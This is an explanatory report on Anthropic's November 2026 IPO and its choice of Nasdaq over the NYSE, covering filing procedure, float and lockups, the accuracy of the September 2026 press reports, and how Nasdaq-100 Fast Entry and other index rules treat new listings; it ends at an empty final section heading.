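# Anthropic's choice of Nasdaq over the New York Stock Exchange for its 2026 listing

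## What a company chooses when it picks a stock exchange

Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude AI models, first sold shares to the general public in November 2026 and listed them on Nasdaq rather than the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE). The choice between the two determines which listing rules a company must follow and which exchange runs the auctions that open and close each day's trading in its shares, but not where the shares trade. For a very large company, it also affects which funds must buy the shares, because some stock indices accept only shares listed on one exchange, and funds that follow those indices have to buy what the indices contain.

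Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, so it must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of others affected by its conduct and the public purpose in its charter. Its stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly. Before its listing, Anthropic raised $65 billion in a private funding round on May 28, 2026, which valued the company at $965 billion, according to Anthropic (2026).

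### From the first filing to the first trade

An initial public offering (IPO) is a company's first sale of shares to the public. Companies hold one to raise money and to make it easier for existing shareholders to sell their shares. *Anthropic confidentially files for IPO after raising $65 billion* (Fiegerman, 2026) gives both reasons for the listing plans of Anthropic, its rival OpenAI and the rocket company SpaceX, all of which were preparing to list in the same year. Analysts at Wedbush Securities, in a note quoted in NPR's *AI giant Anthropic prepares to sell stock to the public* (2026), called it a race to reach the public markets.

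Unless an exemption applies, a US company must register a sale of shares with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, before offering them to the public. It usually does this on Form S-1. Most of an S-1 is the prospectus, which describes the business, its finances, its risks and the terms of the sale. SEC staff check the document for missing or unclear disclosure and for conflicts with accounting standards. The SEC's *Updated Investor Bulletin*, a guide for people considering buying shares in an IPO, stresses that the staff do not judge whether the shares are a good investment.

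A company can submit the first draft of its S-1 to the SEC privately. According to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, Congress opened this route in 2012 to "emerging growth companies", which now generally means companies with less than $1.235 billion in revenue, and the SEC extended it to all companies in 2017. Anthropic needed the extension because its revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 alone, according to Dina (2026), in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*. A private draft stays off EDGAR, the SEC's public database, so the company can answer the staff's comments and revise its text before competitors and reporters read it.

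Anthropic took this step on June 1, 2026, four days after the funding round. In a short notice, Anthropic (2026) said that it had submitted a draft S-1, which gave it the option to go public once the SEC had finished its review. It said it had not yet set a price or a number of shares, and it did not name an exchange.

In *Draft Registration Statement Processing Procedures Expanded*, the SEC's staff agreed to review drafts privately on the condition that the company publish its registration statement and earlier drafts at least 15 days before its road show. A road show is a series of meetings at which managers and bankers pitch the shares to large investors. The SEC loosened other parts of the procedure in 2025 but kept this condition, as the law firm Fried Frank (2025) noted.

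Anthropic waited the minimum 15 days between publicly filing its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on October 26 and opening its road show on November 10. Companies normally disclose a planned listing in the prospectus, and Anthropic did so on the first page. Outsiders therefore had no public filing in which to look up the exchange during the 147 days between the June notice and the October filing.

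At the start of the road show, Anthropic (2026) proposed to sell 825 million shares, including some from existing stockholders, at $70 to $78 each. The underwriters, the investment banks that manage and sell an IPO, were led by Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley. They asked investors how many shares they would like and at what price, and recorded the answers in an order book. The company and the underwriters use the order book to negotiate the final price, and the exchange has no part in setting it. The two sides want partly different things. A higher price raises more money for the company and, since underwriters usually take a percentage, a larger fee for them. But the underwriters also have to sell every share, mostly to institutions whose business they want to keep, and those clients are happiest when the price rises after they buy.

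Demand was evidently strong. On November 18 Anthropic (2026) announced a price of $83, above the top of the range, and a larger sale of 980 million shares. The final terms brought the offering to about $81 billion, compared with about $64 billion at the top of the original range. The SEC declared the registration effective the same day, which allowed the sale to go ahead, and the shares began trading on November 19.

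The share count rose again when Anthropic's underwriters used their over-allotment option, a common right to buy extra shares at the IPO price within a set period. They had 30 days to buy up to 147 million more shares and had taken all of them by the time the offering closed on November 20. The final figures from Anthropic (2026) were 1.127 billion shares and $93.5 billion before costs. Alongside the public sale, seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, privately bought another 313 million non-voting shares at the same price, for about $26 billion.

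### Why few shares trade at first

The sale of more than a billion shares still left most of Anthropic with shareholders who could not sell, or had no plans to. Their shares are not part of the *float*, which is the portion of a company's shares that the public can trade. If a company has 1,000 shares and its founders and business partners keep 900, its float is 100 shares, or 10%. Anthropic's largest holders of this kind include Amazon, which owned nearly 15% of the company when trading began, and Google, which owned about 14%, according to Bloomberg figures that Dina relayed.

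A *lockup* keeps the float small by barring insiders and early investors from selling their shares for a set time after an IPO, typically 180 days. Companies can loosen this restriction. Anthropic let its staff sell 10% of their shares on the first day but made them wait to sell the rest.

SEC staff warn that the price of a popular new share can climb steeply during a lockup, when heavy demand meets a limited supply. The price may then fall when the lockup expires, because many shares may come up for sale at once. Underwriters add to the early shortage by discouraging "flipping", the quick resale of IPO shares, for instance by denying shares in later offerings to clients who have flipped before. Any large investor that must buy in the first weeks, whatever the price, does so when unusually few shares are for sale.

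### What the listing exchange does

A listing exchange admits a company's shares, applies its listing rules to the company and runs the official opening and closing auctions. The rules cover matters such as the make-up of the board, and they bind the company for as long as it stays listed there. Anthropic applied to the Nasdaq Global Select Market, the Nasdaq tier with the strictest entry standards.

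In its S-1, Anthropic described itself as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, meaning that one holder or group has more than half the votes in the election of directors. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally, while a separate trust elects a majority of the board. Nasdaq excuses controlled companies from some of its requirements for independent directors. The NYSE has much the same exemption, so Anthropic's controlled status probably did not push it towards either exchange.

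The auctions matter more to investors. An auction collects buy and sell orders and executes them together at one price. The opening auction sets the price of the first trade, which for a newly listed company is its first market price. The closing auction sets the official closing price, which funds use to value their holdings. Many index funds try to trade at exactly that price. According to the brokerage Rosenblatt, trading at the close made up 7.93% of all US share volume in July 2026, and about a sixth of that trading took place off the exchanges.

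The exchange charges the company a fee for these services when it lists and another every year. These fees are negligible next to a $93.5 billion offering, so they are unlikely to explain on their own where a company of this size lists.

Trading between the auctions is a different business, and the listing exchange has no monopoly on it. Suppose someone buys 100 Anthropic shares through a broker at noon. The trade may take place on Nasdaq, on one of the NYSE's systems, on an exchange of the third large operator, Cboe, or on no exchange at all. The three operators together handled 45.1% of US share volume in February 2026, according to SIFMA's *Equities and Options Monthly Metrics February 2026* (2026), a publication of the securities industry's trade association. By July, off-exchange trading had reached 50.1% of the total, as Cboe's *Market Metrics That Matter* (2026) records. Some of that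 volume goes through "dark pools", private systems that were designed for large anonymous orders and need not display their quotations. The trades themselves do not stay hidden. Operators must report them, and they appear on the same consolidated tape as exchange trades, as FINRA's *Where Do Stocks Trade?* explains. (FINRA is the brokerage industry's self-regulator.)

Nasdaq and the NYSE routinely trade each other's listings. When a technical fault stopped trading on the NYSE for several hours in July 2015, NYSE-listed shares kept trading on Nasdaq and on BATS, an exchange that Cboe later bought (MarketWatch, *NYSE-listed Stocks Trading On Other Markets*, 2015). The NYSE said its Pillar trading platform would support trading in all 8,000 securities listed on any US stock exchange, so Anthropic's shares can still trade on the NYSE's systems. The NYSE loses the listing fees, the official opening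 and closing auctions and some prestige, but it can still compete for the trading in between.

### Nasdaq, the NYSE and the indices

The NYSE is much older than Nasdaq. It traces its origin to 1792, when 24 brokers and merchants signed an agreement under a buttonwood tree on Wall Street. It now belongs to Intercontinental Exchange, which also runs futures markets, and it still has a physical trading floor. Its traditional clients are large, long-established companies. According to the consumer-finance site SmartAsset, it has more than 2,300 listings and a reputation for high-quality ones.

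Nasdaq, now owned by Nasdaq, Inc., opened in 1971 as an electronic quotation system with no trading floor. Young technology companies such as Intel listed there early, and many stayed as they grew. People still associate Nasdaq with technology companies and the NYSE with older, established ones, but companies have listed against that pattern for years. The software company Salesforce listed on the NYSE in 2004, and PepsiCo moved from the NYSE to Nasdaq in 2017.

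If the shares trade on every exchange wherever they are listed, and both exchanges can run an auction and enforce a rulebook, the remaining difference is largely in the indices. A stock index is a list of companies with a formula for combining their share prices into one number. Each company's *index weight* is its portion of the total. In an index of three companies counted at $60 billion, $30 billion and $10 billion, the weights are 60%, 30% and 10%. The index's owner decides which shares to count. A company worth $100 billion with a 10% float is counted at $100 billion if the index includes every share, but at $10 billion if it includes only the float.

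An *index fund* holds the shares in an index, in the same proportions as the index. If a company enters an index with a weight of 2%, a $1 billion fund that follows the index has to buy $20 million of the company's shares, even if the fund's manager thinks they are overpriced. Many Americans own index funds through 401(k) plans, the retirement accounts that employers offer. Revell (2026) wrote in *Anthropic makes stock market debut* that people who never chose to buy Anthropic would come to own some of it through these plans.

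The choice of exchange affects which stock indices a company can join. Nasdaq, Inc. owns the Nasdaq-100, an index of 100 of the largest non-financial companies listed on Nasdaq, and funds around the world follow it. A company listed on the NYSE cannot join it, however large. The S&P 500, the best-known American index, belongs to S&P Dow Jones Indices, which runs no listing exchange and accepts companies from both exchanges. The NYSE has its own indices, but none has a comparable following among funds.

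A company that lists on Nasdaq can hope to join both the Nasdaq-100 and the S&P 500. Listing on the NYSE rules out the Nasdaq-100 and gives no advantage in joining the S&P 500. Nasdaq competes for listings and also writes the admission rules for the Nasdaq-100, which depends on those listings. In 2026 it added a rule called Fast Entry, which lets a very large new listing join the index after 15 trading days, and the NYSE had no equivalent to offer Anthropic.

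## What was reported in September 2026 and what the filings confirmed

On Sunday, September 13, 2026, Business Insider and Bloomberg each reported that Anthropic had chosen Nasdaq, each citing one unnamed person for the choice. Anthropic did not publicly name an exchange until it filed its prospectus 43 days later. That filing and the final terms in November show which parts of the two reports were right.

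### The two reports

Business Insider was probably the first to report that Anthropic had picked Nasdaq. One person told it about the choice, and another said that the company planned to list in October. The earliest dated record of the story is 凤凰网's *Anthropic据悉选择在纳斯达克上市进行IPO* (2026), a two-sentence summary that the Chinese news portal posted at 00:16 on September 14, Beijing time, or 12:16 p.m. on Sunday in New York. A longer summary on the same portal, *Anthropic被曝选定纳斯达克，目标10月上市* (2026), adds that the valuation could be up to $2 trillion, that Anthropic had not yet filed publicly, and that the date and valuation could still change.

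Bloomberg's story was out by Sunday evening. 金融界's *锚定纳斯达克！Anthropic 冲刺创纪录 IPO，募资规模剑指 SpaceX* (2026), a Chinese version of it, has a time stamp equivalent to 7:10 p.m. in New York. These stamps give only the latest time each original could have appeared, so the gap between the Business Insider and Bloomberg stories may have been much shorter than seven hours. Ведомости's *Anthropic выбрала Nasdaq для проведения потенциально рекордного IPO* (2026) called the IPO "potentially record" on September 13, which ended in Moscow at 5 p.m. New York time. Bloomberg emphasized the record more than Business Insider did, so its story may have been out by then.

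An unnamed source told Bloomberg that Anthropic had selected Nasdaq, wanted to raise at least as much as SpaceX had, and could go public as soon as October. Bloomberg added, based on listing data, that the year's four largest US IPOs had all gone to Nasdaq. The story mentioned SpaceX's offering in June and a $26.5 billion sale in July by the South Korean chipmaker SK Hynix. SK Hynix had traded in Seoul for decades, so its sale was a first US listing rather than strictly an IPO.

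The Indian newspaper Business Standard carried Bloomberg's text under a headline in which Anthropic "picks" Nasdaq. The news digest BriefTea condensed that text under the title *AI chatbot maker Anthropic considers Nasdaq for the $2Trillion IPO in October*, which implied that the company was still deciding, although both original reports described a choice already made.

The fundraising target had more than one source. On August 21, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) ran an earlier Bloomberg story in which several people said that Anthropic expected to match or beat the size of SpaceX's IPO. They also said that Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, had avoided discussing valuation in recent investor briefings.

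The summaries of the September reports contain no comment from Anthropic, Nasdaq or the NYSE, but they are shortened versions and may omit a line such as "Anthropic declined to comment." The NYSE did not respond when Reuters asked for comment after the shares began trading, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Listing Extends Nasdaq's Dominant Run Against Arch-rival NYSE* (2026).

The stakes for both exchanges had just risen because Anthropic's was the only one left of the three giant listings that bankers had expected in 2026. SpaceX had already listed on Nasdaq, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that his company would not go public that year because of safety concerns.

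### The exchange was right and the month was wrong

In its public filing of October 26, Anthropic said it planned to list its Class A shares on the Nasdaq Global Select Market under the ticker ANT (Malik, 2026, *Anthropic files for IPO, plans Nasdaq listing under 'ANT' ticker*). This confirmed the main claim of both September stories. The size of the sale remained unknown because Anthropic had not yet set the number of shares or the price (Free Press Journal, *Anthropic Files S-1 With SEC For Proposed IPO*). Press estimates still ranged widely. The New Indian Express' *Anthropic files for IPO, eyes up to $100 billion* (2026) says the company could raise up to $100 billion and could be valued at $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion.

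Anthropic again named Nasdaq and the same ticker when it announced the final price on November 18, and trading began the next day. Bloomberg had written "as soon as October", which a November listing does not strictly contradict. Business Insider's source had described October as the plan, but trading began 19 days after the month ended.

By then the timetable had already slipped once. In August the technology news site The Information reported that Anthropic would publish its prospectus after Labor Day, September 7, and might list in late September or early October, according to The Standard's *Anthropic plans to publicly unveil IPO prospectus after Labor Day*. On September 4, Reuters reported a later schedule, carried in the Pakistani newspaper The Express Tribune's *Anthropic delays IPO launch* (2026). Under that schedule, the prospectus would come out in late September, marketing would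 start in mid-October at the earliest, and the listing would follow days before the US midterm elections of November 3.

The timing of the offering depended partly on a $15 billion revolving credit facility, which would let Anthropic borrow, repay and borrow again up to that limit. Anthropic was still arranging the facility and had planned to complete the deal in early September. The Next Web's *Anthropic will reportedly list days before the US midterm elections* describes the facility as the "gate" to the offering. Nobody involved had said that the election affected the timing.

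Reuters' schedule was compatible with the October listing date that Business Insider and Bloomberg reported nine days later. Anthropic took 24 days to get from its public filing to its first trade. At that pace, it would have had to file publicly by October 6 to list by October 30, the last trading day of the month. A late-September prospectus would have met that deadline with days to spare. Because Anthropic filed on October 26, the 15-day rule meant the road show could not start before November 10.

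The credit facility accounts for the first delay, from early to late September. The reason for the further month's delay is less clear. The facility may have taken longer than planned, or the SEC's staff may have had more questions about the draft. The SEC normally publishes its correspondence with a company no earlier than 20 business days after the registration takes effect, so outsiders may be able to check the second possibility from mid-December.

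### The final terms

Anthropic and its existing stockholders sold 980 million Class A shares at $83 each, for a total of $81.34 billion. According to Anthropic, the stockholders sold 23.6 million of those shares, worth about $1.96 billion, and the company received none of that money. Anthropic had been considering a sale by existing stockholders since at least August, when The Information noted that SpaceX's existing stockholders had sold no shares in its IPO.

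The private placement of about $26 billion in Class N shares was a separate transaction open only to the seven corporate buyers, so it does not belong in a comparison of public offerings.

At its IPO price of $83 a share, Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*), a quarter less than the $2 trillion that Business Insider had mentioned in September as an upper estimate.

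### Was it a record?

For part of November, the claim that Anthropic would match SpaceX looked doubtful. SpaceX raised $75 billion at first, and about $86 billion after its underwriters used their over-allotment option. The terms Anthropic proposed at the start of its road show would have raised at most $64.35 billion, or about $74 billion with a 15% over-allotment option, which was still less than SpaceX's initial $75 billion.

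Bloomberg's source may have been counting the private placement as well. A day before the Nasdaq reports, Vedomosti had a headline about a possible investment by Nvidia in the IPO, so the idea of large corporate buyers was already circulating. Or the company may have started low and waited to see how strong demand was. Either way, the public offering passed SpaceX's only because, during the road show, Anthropic and its underwriters raised the number of shares by 19% and set a price 6% above the top of the range.

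*Anthropic IPO prices at $83 a share, above range, at about $1.5tn* (Dina, 2026) described a share sale "that tops SpaceX" on the evening of November 18. At $81.34 billion, the sale was a record when compared with SpaceX's initial $75 billion, but it was about $5 billion short of SpaceX's completed total, though Anthropic's underwriters had not yet used their own over-allotment option.

Their use of it in full, which Anthropic announced on November 20, added $12.2 billion and removed the ambiguity.

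| Amount raised, before costs | SpaceX | Anthropic | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial sale | $75 billion | $81.34 billion | 8.5% |
| With the over-allotment option | $86.25 billion | $93.54 billion | 8.5% |
| With the option, counting only shares sold by the company | $86.25 billion | $91.58 billion | 6.2% |

The first two percentages match because both over-allotment options were 15% of the original offering. Anthropic's added 147 million shares to the original 980 million. SpaceX's raised its total from $75 billion to $86.25 billion, which some news reports round to $86.2 billion and others to $86.3 billion.

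On any like-for-like comparison, Anthropic's IPO was the largest ever by money raised, but the margin was modest and would have disappeared if the underwriters had not used the option. SpaceX listed the same year at a higher valuation, $1.75 trillion compared with Anthropic's $1.5 trillion.

### What one unnamed source can establish

A single anonymous source can be enough to support a report about the choice of exchange, though it is weak support for most stories. By mid-September, people at Anthropic, its banks, its law firms and probably both exchanges would have known which exchange Anthropic had chosen. The prospectus was also going to name the exchange within weeks, so an error would soon have been exposed. The same conditions applied to the price. Compton (2026), in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, blowing past target range*, got the $83 figure from a source, and Anthropic announced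 the same price that day.

The second report added less certainty than a fully independent one would have. The same person may have spoken to both newsrooms, or Bloomberg's reporters may have sought confirmation after reading Business Insider. An error would have been much less likely if the reports came from two people with separate knowledge of the decision than if they came from one. The October filing settled which exchange Anthropic had chosen, but the sourcing still matters for any other conclusions drawn from the September stories.

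The reports do not give the source's job or employer, so a reader cannot tell what that person was in a position to know, or whether they had an interest in presenting the choice in a certain way. This matters most for Anthropic's reasons, because many people can know which exchange a company has chosen without knowing why. A Nasdaq executive would know what Nasdaq had offered but would have to guess which part of the offer persuaded Anthropic. A banker would know what advice the bank had given, but perhaps not whether it was decisive. The reports also do not establish when Anthropic decided or how close it came to choosing the NYSE.

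Business Insider's story also covered what a Nasdaq listing brings. The longer summary on 凤凰网 says that companies must list on Nasdaq to be eligible for the Nasdaq-100, and that the two exchanges set a new share's opening price differently. This looks like background that a reporter would add to any story about a large listing, rather than Anthropic's motive. The summary attributes neither point to an unnamed source, and the same passage mentions Nasdaq's technical failure during Facebook's 2012 debut, which would count against choosing Nasdaq. The eligibility requirement is real and appears in the index's published rules.

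## What the index rulebooks say about newly listed companies

Nasdaq rewrote much of the Nasdaq-100's rulebook in 2026 but kept the requirement of a Nasdaq listing. Under the older rules, a Nasdaq listing would have made Anthropic a candidate for the index, but the company might have waited more than a year to join. The new rules cut the wait to about a month.

### The Nasdaq-100 before May 2026

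Until the end of April 2026, every newly listed company had a waiting period of at least three months. Nasdaq counts only full calendar months after the month of listing, so a company that listed on November 19 would have completed the wait at the end of February.

When Nasdaq (2026) proposed the new rules, it explained that the old ones let it add companies to the index only at the annual reconstitution in December, as replacements for members that had dropped out, or after a member had spun off part of its business. A vacancy went to the largest eligible company, which would probably have been Anthropic from March 2027. If no member had dropped out, Anthropic would have waited until December 2027.

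The older rulebook also required a float of at least 10%. Nasdaq added this requirement on June 24, 2024, and its change log shows no float requirement before then (Nasdaq, 2026). Nasdaq counted any company that met the minimum at the full value of its listed shares, even if its float was only 11%.

Anthropic's float would probably have fallen short of 10% at first. Its IPO put 1.127 billion shares on the market. The $1.5 trillion valuation at the IPO price implies about 18 billion shares in total, or a float of about 6%. MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026) gives a market value of $1.58 trillion at $121.04 a share, which implies only 13 billion shares and a float of nearly 9%. The higher share count probably includes staff awards or unlisted shares that the lower one leaves out. The shares that staff could sell on the first day would raise both percentages.

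### How Fast Entry works

Nasdaq published its proposal in early February 2026 and took comments until February 27. It argued that large new listings were joining the index later than investors would reasonably expect. Bloomberg Law's *Nasdaq Mulls New ‘Fast Entry’ Rule Ahead of Big IPOs Like SpaceX* (2026) linked the timing to the technology giants planning to go public that year. A critic quoted in Global Finance called the change an inducement to list on Nasdaq.

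Under the final rules, which took effect on May 1 (Nasdaq, 2026), a new company can skip the three-month wait if its full market value, including any unlisted shares, would place it in the top 40 among current members. At the end of 2025, that required a market value of roughly $100 billion. Nasdaq ranks the company at the close of its seventh trading day. If it qualifies, Nasdaq announces the addition after the close on the tenth day and normally makes it after the close on the fifteenth, so the company counts in the index from the next trading day.

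No member has to leave when a company joins this way, so the index can temporarily have more than 100 companies. The new company must still meet the index's other conditions. Companies outside the top 40 still wait three months.

Under another 2026 change, the ranking counts unlisted shares, which helps companies whose founders or partners hold large blocks of shares in classes that do not trade. Anthropic has such shares, including its corporate investors' non-voting shares, but it is worth so much more than $100 billion that it would have made the top 40 without them.

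### What changed between the proposal and the final rule

Nasdaq originally proposed counting companies with few tradable shares at up to five times their float, but it cut the multiple to three. It also proposed that entry would always come after 15 trading days. The final rule allows a later date when Fast Entry would fall close to one of the index's scheduled reviews, and that exception determined Anthropic's entry date.

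Nasdaq had proposed to exempt Fast Entry companies from its liquidity test, but the final rule requires their shares to trade an average of at least $5 million a day from the first day. The requirement is unlikely to exclude any company worth more than $100 billion.

Nasdaq (2026) reported in its summary of comments that asset managers and index fund managers mostly supported Fast Entry. Some wanted a longer wait, and others preferred a wait closer to the five to ten days that other indices allow. Several individual investors objected in almost identical letters, arguing that a shorter wait would give the market less time to settle on a price and could steer index funds' money into unproven or overvalued companies. Nasdaq gave no numbers for either side and named no respondents, so outsiders cannot check how strong the support was.

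The individual investors' objection is about price more than size. In its Q&A on the changes, Nasdaq (2026) replied that companies large enough for Fast Entry are already well known and trade heavily, which should help the market find a price sooner. That is plausible for Anthropic, although its shares rose nearly 50% from their closing low in six trading days, according to MarketWatch. The market had evidently not settled on a price by the seventh day, when Nasdaq ranked the company.

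### The low-float adjustment

The low-float adjustment replaced the 10% minimum. It limits the value at which Nasdaq counts a company when it calculates index weights:

*Counted value = share price × the smaller of (listed shares) and (3 × float shares)*

Nasdaq takes a company's float as a percentage of its listed shares and counts three times that percentage, up to a maximum of 100%. A company reaches full weight when its float is one third of its listed shares. CME Group, which runs futures markets, applied the rule to SpaceX before its IPO. With an estimated float of 4.3%, SpaceX would count as if 12.9% of its shares were available.

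The table shows how much of a company's listed value Nasdaq would have counted under each version of the rules.

| Float | Before June 24, 2024 | June 24, 2024 to April 30, 2026 | February 2026 proposal | Since May 1, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3% | 100% | Not admitted | 21.5% | 12.9% |
| 6% | 100% | Not admitted | 30% | 18% |
| 12% | 100% | 100% | 60% | 36% |
| 25% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
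| 40% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Nasdaq describes the new limit as more conservative than what it replaced. That is true for companies with floats between 10% and a third, which now count for less than before. Below 10%, the new rule is looser, because Nasdaq now admits companies it would have turned away in 2025. SpaceX was in that range, and Anthropic probably was too, so the change relaxed the rules for the giant listings of 2026. The new rule was stricter for them only than the rules before June 2024, when either company could have entered at full weight.

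Index funds own only a small part of each company in the index, so counting a company at three times its float does not mean that funds must buy three times the shares available. Nasdaq calculates that if a company were worth $1 trillion and had a 6% float, funds following the index would need about a tenth of that float.

The uncertainty about Anthropic's total share count also mostly doesn't affect the result, because the formula's counted value depends only on the float and the price as long as the float is below a third of all shares. With the 1.127 billion shares from the IPO and the IPO price of $83, the formula gives a counted value of about $281 billion, less than a fifth of the $1.5 trillion valuation. Nasdaq's figure will differ because it uses the price and float on a reference date (November 30 for December) and may count some additional staff shares.

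Nasdaq also uses this reference date to determine which shares can count. Anthropic's underwriters had taken their extra shares by November 20, early enough for Nasdaq to include them. But Nasdaq does not count locked-up shares before the lockup ends. According to EconoTimes' *ANT Climbs as MSCI's Dec. 1 Anthropic Addition Approaches* (2026), holders of up to 303 million restricted securities may become free to sell on December 15. That is six days before Anthropic enters the index but two weeks after the reference date, so Nasdaq should not count those shares until its March 2027 review. If all of them were added to the float, Anthropic's counted value would rise by about 27% at an unchanged price, and index funds would have to buy more.

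When a company enters the index between scheduled reviews, Nasdaq uses its counted value to set its weight between those of the companies just above and below it. For example, if a newcomer counts at $300 billion, and its neighbors count at $200 billion with a weight of 1.2% and $400 billion with a weight of 2%, its weight is 1.6%, halfway between theirs. Nasdaq has less need for this method in December because it recalculates every member's weight from its counted value. It then reduces the weights of the largest companies if they breach certain limits, which can leave slightly more weight for smaller companies.

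### Why Anthropic enters on December 21

Anthropic began trading on Thursday, November 19. The market was closed for Thanksgiving on November 26, so Anthropic's seventh trading day was November 30, its tenth was December 3 and its fifteenth is December 10. On the normal timetable, Anthropic would enter the Nasdaq-100 at the open on December 11. Nasdaq has instead scheduled the entry for December 21, six trading days later.

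After the consultation, Nasdaq added an exception for companies whose fifteenth trading day falls in the same calendar month as a scheduled review. If the company's seventh trading day is on or before the review's reference date, Nasdaq adds the company as part of the review. If the seventh day is later, the company must wait until at least five trading days after the review takes effect.

The reference date for the December review is the last trading day of November, which was also Anthropic's seventh trading day, so Anthropic met the deadline with no days to spare. The review takes effect on Monday, December 21, the first trading day after the third Friday in December. If Anthropic had listed one day later, it could not have joined the index before December 29.

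The October listing that Business Insider and Bloomberg described in September would have avoided the exception. A company that began trading on October 30 would have completed its fifteenth trading day on November 19 and entered the index the next morning. The IPO delay therefore postponed Anthropic's index entry by about a month.

SpaceX listed on June 12, ten days before that month's review took effect, but its fifteenth trading day was July 6. Because that day was not in the same month as the review, the exception did not apply, and Nasdaq could add SpaceX on the normal timetable.

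Nasdaq announced Anthropic's entry after the close on December 3, the tenth trading day, as the rules require. TMTPost's *Anthropic将于12月21日纳入纳斯达克100指数* reports that Nasdaq cited Fast Entry and said the addition would coincide with the annual reconstitution. Nasdaq will announce the other additions and removals after the close on December 11. It normally fills exactly 100 places at this review, so Anthropic will probably take one of them instead of becoming a temporary 101st member.

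On November 17, two days before the shares began trading, Bloomberg used the published method to work out the date, December 21. Business Standard carried the story as *Anthropic may take longer than SpaceX to join major stock indexes* (2026).

### How the other index owners treat new listings

S&P Dow Jones Indices considered making it easier for very large companies to join the S&P 500, but announced on June 4, 2026 that it would keep the existing rules, according to the fund manager Invesco. A company must have traded publicly for 12 months and have a float of at least 10%. It must also have made a profit in its latest quarter and over its last four quarters combined, as the fund company Vanguard noted in *A small step for SpaceX; not a giant leap for indexing*. Anthropic cannot complete the 12 months before November 2027, and the profit requirement could keep it out for longer.

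FTSE Russell, which runs the Russell 1000 index of large American companies, went further than Nasdaq in shortening the wait. Its *Market Consultation* (2026) announced a rule on May 26 that adds a sufficiently large IPO to the index after the close of its fifth trading day. The size test counts only the shares sold in the IPO, valued at their first closing price. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Could Qualify for Russell 1000 After Nov. 19 Debut* (2026) gave the cutoff as $17.942 billion, and the shares in Anthropic's initial sale were worth more than four times that at the IPO price.

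FTSE Russell also kept a requirement that public investors hold at least 5% of a company's shares and 5% of its votes. It waives the requirement if the company will meet it once lockups end within 12 months. Anthropic may have needed the waiver for votes. Its float is above 5%, but the co-founders' special share has 50.1% of the votes on most matters, which probably left the new public shareholders with less than 5% of the votes.

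Anthropic's fifth trading day was November 25, but FTSE Russell also defers additions that fall in the "lock-down" before a scheduled review, when it holds the list of members steady. It has therefore scheduled Anthropic's entry for after the close on December 11, according to a notice that Bloomberg cited. FTSE Russell (2026) has returned to reviewing its US indices twice a year, and this review is due to be its first December reconstitution in more than three decades.

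MSCI, whose indices many international funds follow, was faster. According to CFi.CN's *Anthropic指数纳入即将生效 机构资金或驱动反弹* (2026), it added Anthropic to its large-company indices after the close on November 30, the seventh trading day. MSCI USA lets a new company in early if its full market value is at least 1.8 times the cutoff for large and medium-sized companies. The same report gives December 21 as the date for Anthropic to join several of FTSE Russell's global indices, including the FTSE All-World.

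The Nasdaq Composite is much broader than the Nasdaq-100. It covers nearly all the companies listed on Nasdaq, including financial ones, and new listings can join without waiting months. News reports often quote it as a measure of technology shares, but few funds follow it, so joining it leads to much less buying of a company's shares than joining the Nasdaq-100.

| Index | Wait for a very large new listing | Treatment of float | Anthropic's entry | Needs a Nasdaq listing? |
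|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq-100 | 15 trading days, or longer near a review | No minimum; counts up to three times the float | December 21, 2026 | Yes |
| Nasdaq Composite | No wait of months | No minimum; counts full listed value | Soon after listing | Yes |
| S&P 500 | 12 months | At least 10%; weights by float | November 2027 at the earliest | No |
| MSCI USA | Early entry above a size cutoff | Weights by float | After the close on November 30, 2026 | No |
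| Russell 1000 | 5 trading days, or longer near a review | At least 5%, with a waiver for lockups; weights by float | After the close on December 11, 2026 | No |
| FTSE All-World | Early entry above a size cutoff | Weights by float | December 21, 2026 | No |

### What a NYSE listing would have cost

Of the indices in the table, only Nasdaq's own depend on the choice between the two exchanges. S&P Dow Jones, MSCI and FTSE Russell accept companies from both and apply the same tests of size, float, profit and time since listing. If Anthropic had listed on the NYSE on the same day and terms, it would have joined MSCI's indices on the same date, kept its place in the Russell schedule and faced the same 12-month wait for the S&P 500.

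If Anthropic had listed on the New York Stock Exchange, it would have been ineligible for the Nasdaq-100, the Nasdaq Composite, and the smaller indices that Nasdaq derives from the Nasdaq-100 or models on it. Nasdaq named 25 of these smaller indices in its February proposal, including an equal-weighted version of the Nasdaq-100 and one limited to technology companies. Missing the Nasdaq-100 would have mattered by far the most. More than 200 investment products with over $800 billion in assets follow it, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic to join Nasdaq-100, with roughly $6 billion in fund buying expected* (2026).

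Nasdaq had this advantage before Fast Entry, because under the older rules Anthropic could have joined the Nasdaq-100 in 2027 once its float had grown. The new rule brought the benefit forward by between three months and a year. The earlier date matters most to shareholders who care about demand for the shares soon after the IPO, and less to a company that expects to stay listed for decades.

Nasdaq's rules had been in force since May 1 and FTSE Russell's since May 26, and S&P Dow Jones had announced its decision by June 4. Anthropic and its bankers could therefore take all of these rules into account when choosing an exchange, unless Anthropic made the choice long before the September reports.

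Listing on the NYSE would not necessarily have kept Anthropic out of the Nasdaq-100 permanently, because it could have moved to Nasdaq later. Fast Entry also covers companies that transfer from another exchange, and they too can normally join the index after 15 trading days on Nasdaq. Walmart switched to Nasdaq in 2025, in what The Financial Express called the biggest exchange transfer ever, and MarketWatch noted that a place in the index has motivated some companies to switch. For Anthropic, switching later would have meant a delay in joining the index and the extra work of changing exchanges.

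Moving in the other direction is harder. If a company in the index transfers its listing to an ineligible exchange, Nasdaq removes it from the index as soon as practicable, and funds that follow the index then have to sell its shares. After December 21, this will give Anthropic a reason to stay on Nasdaq that it did not have when it chose the exchange.

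## What the 2026 listing figures show about Nasdaq and the NYSE

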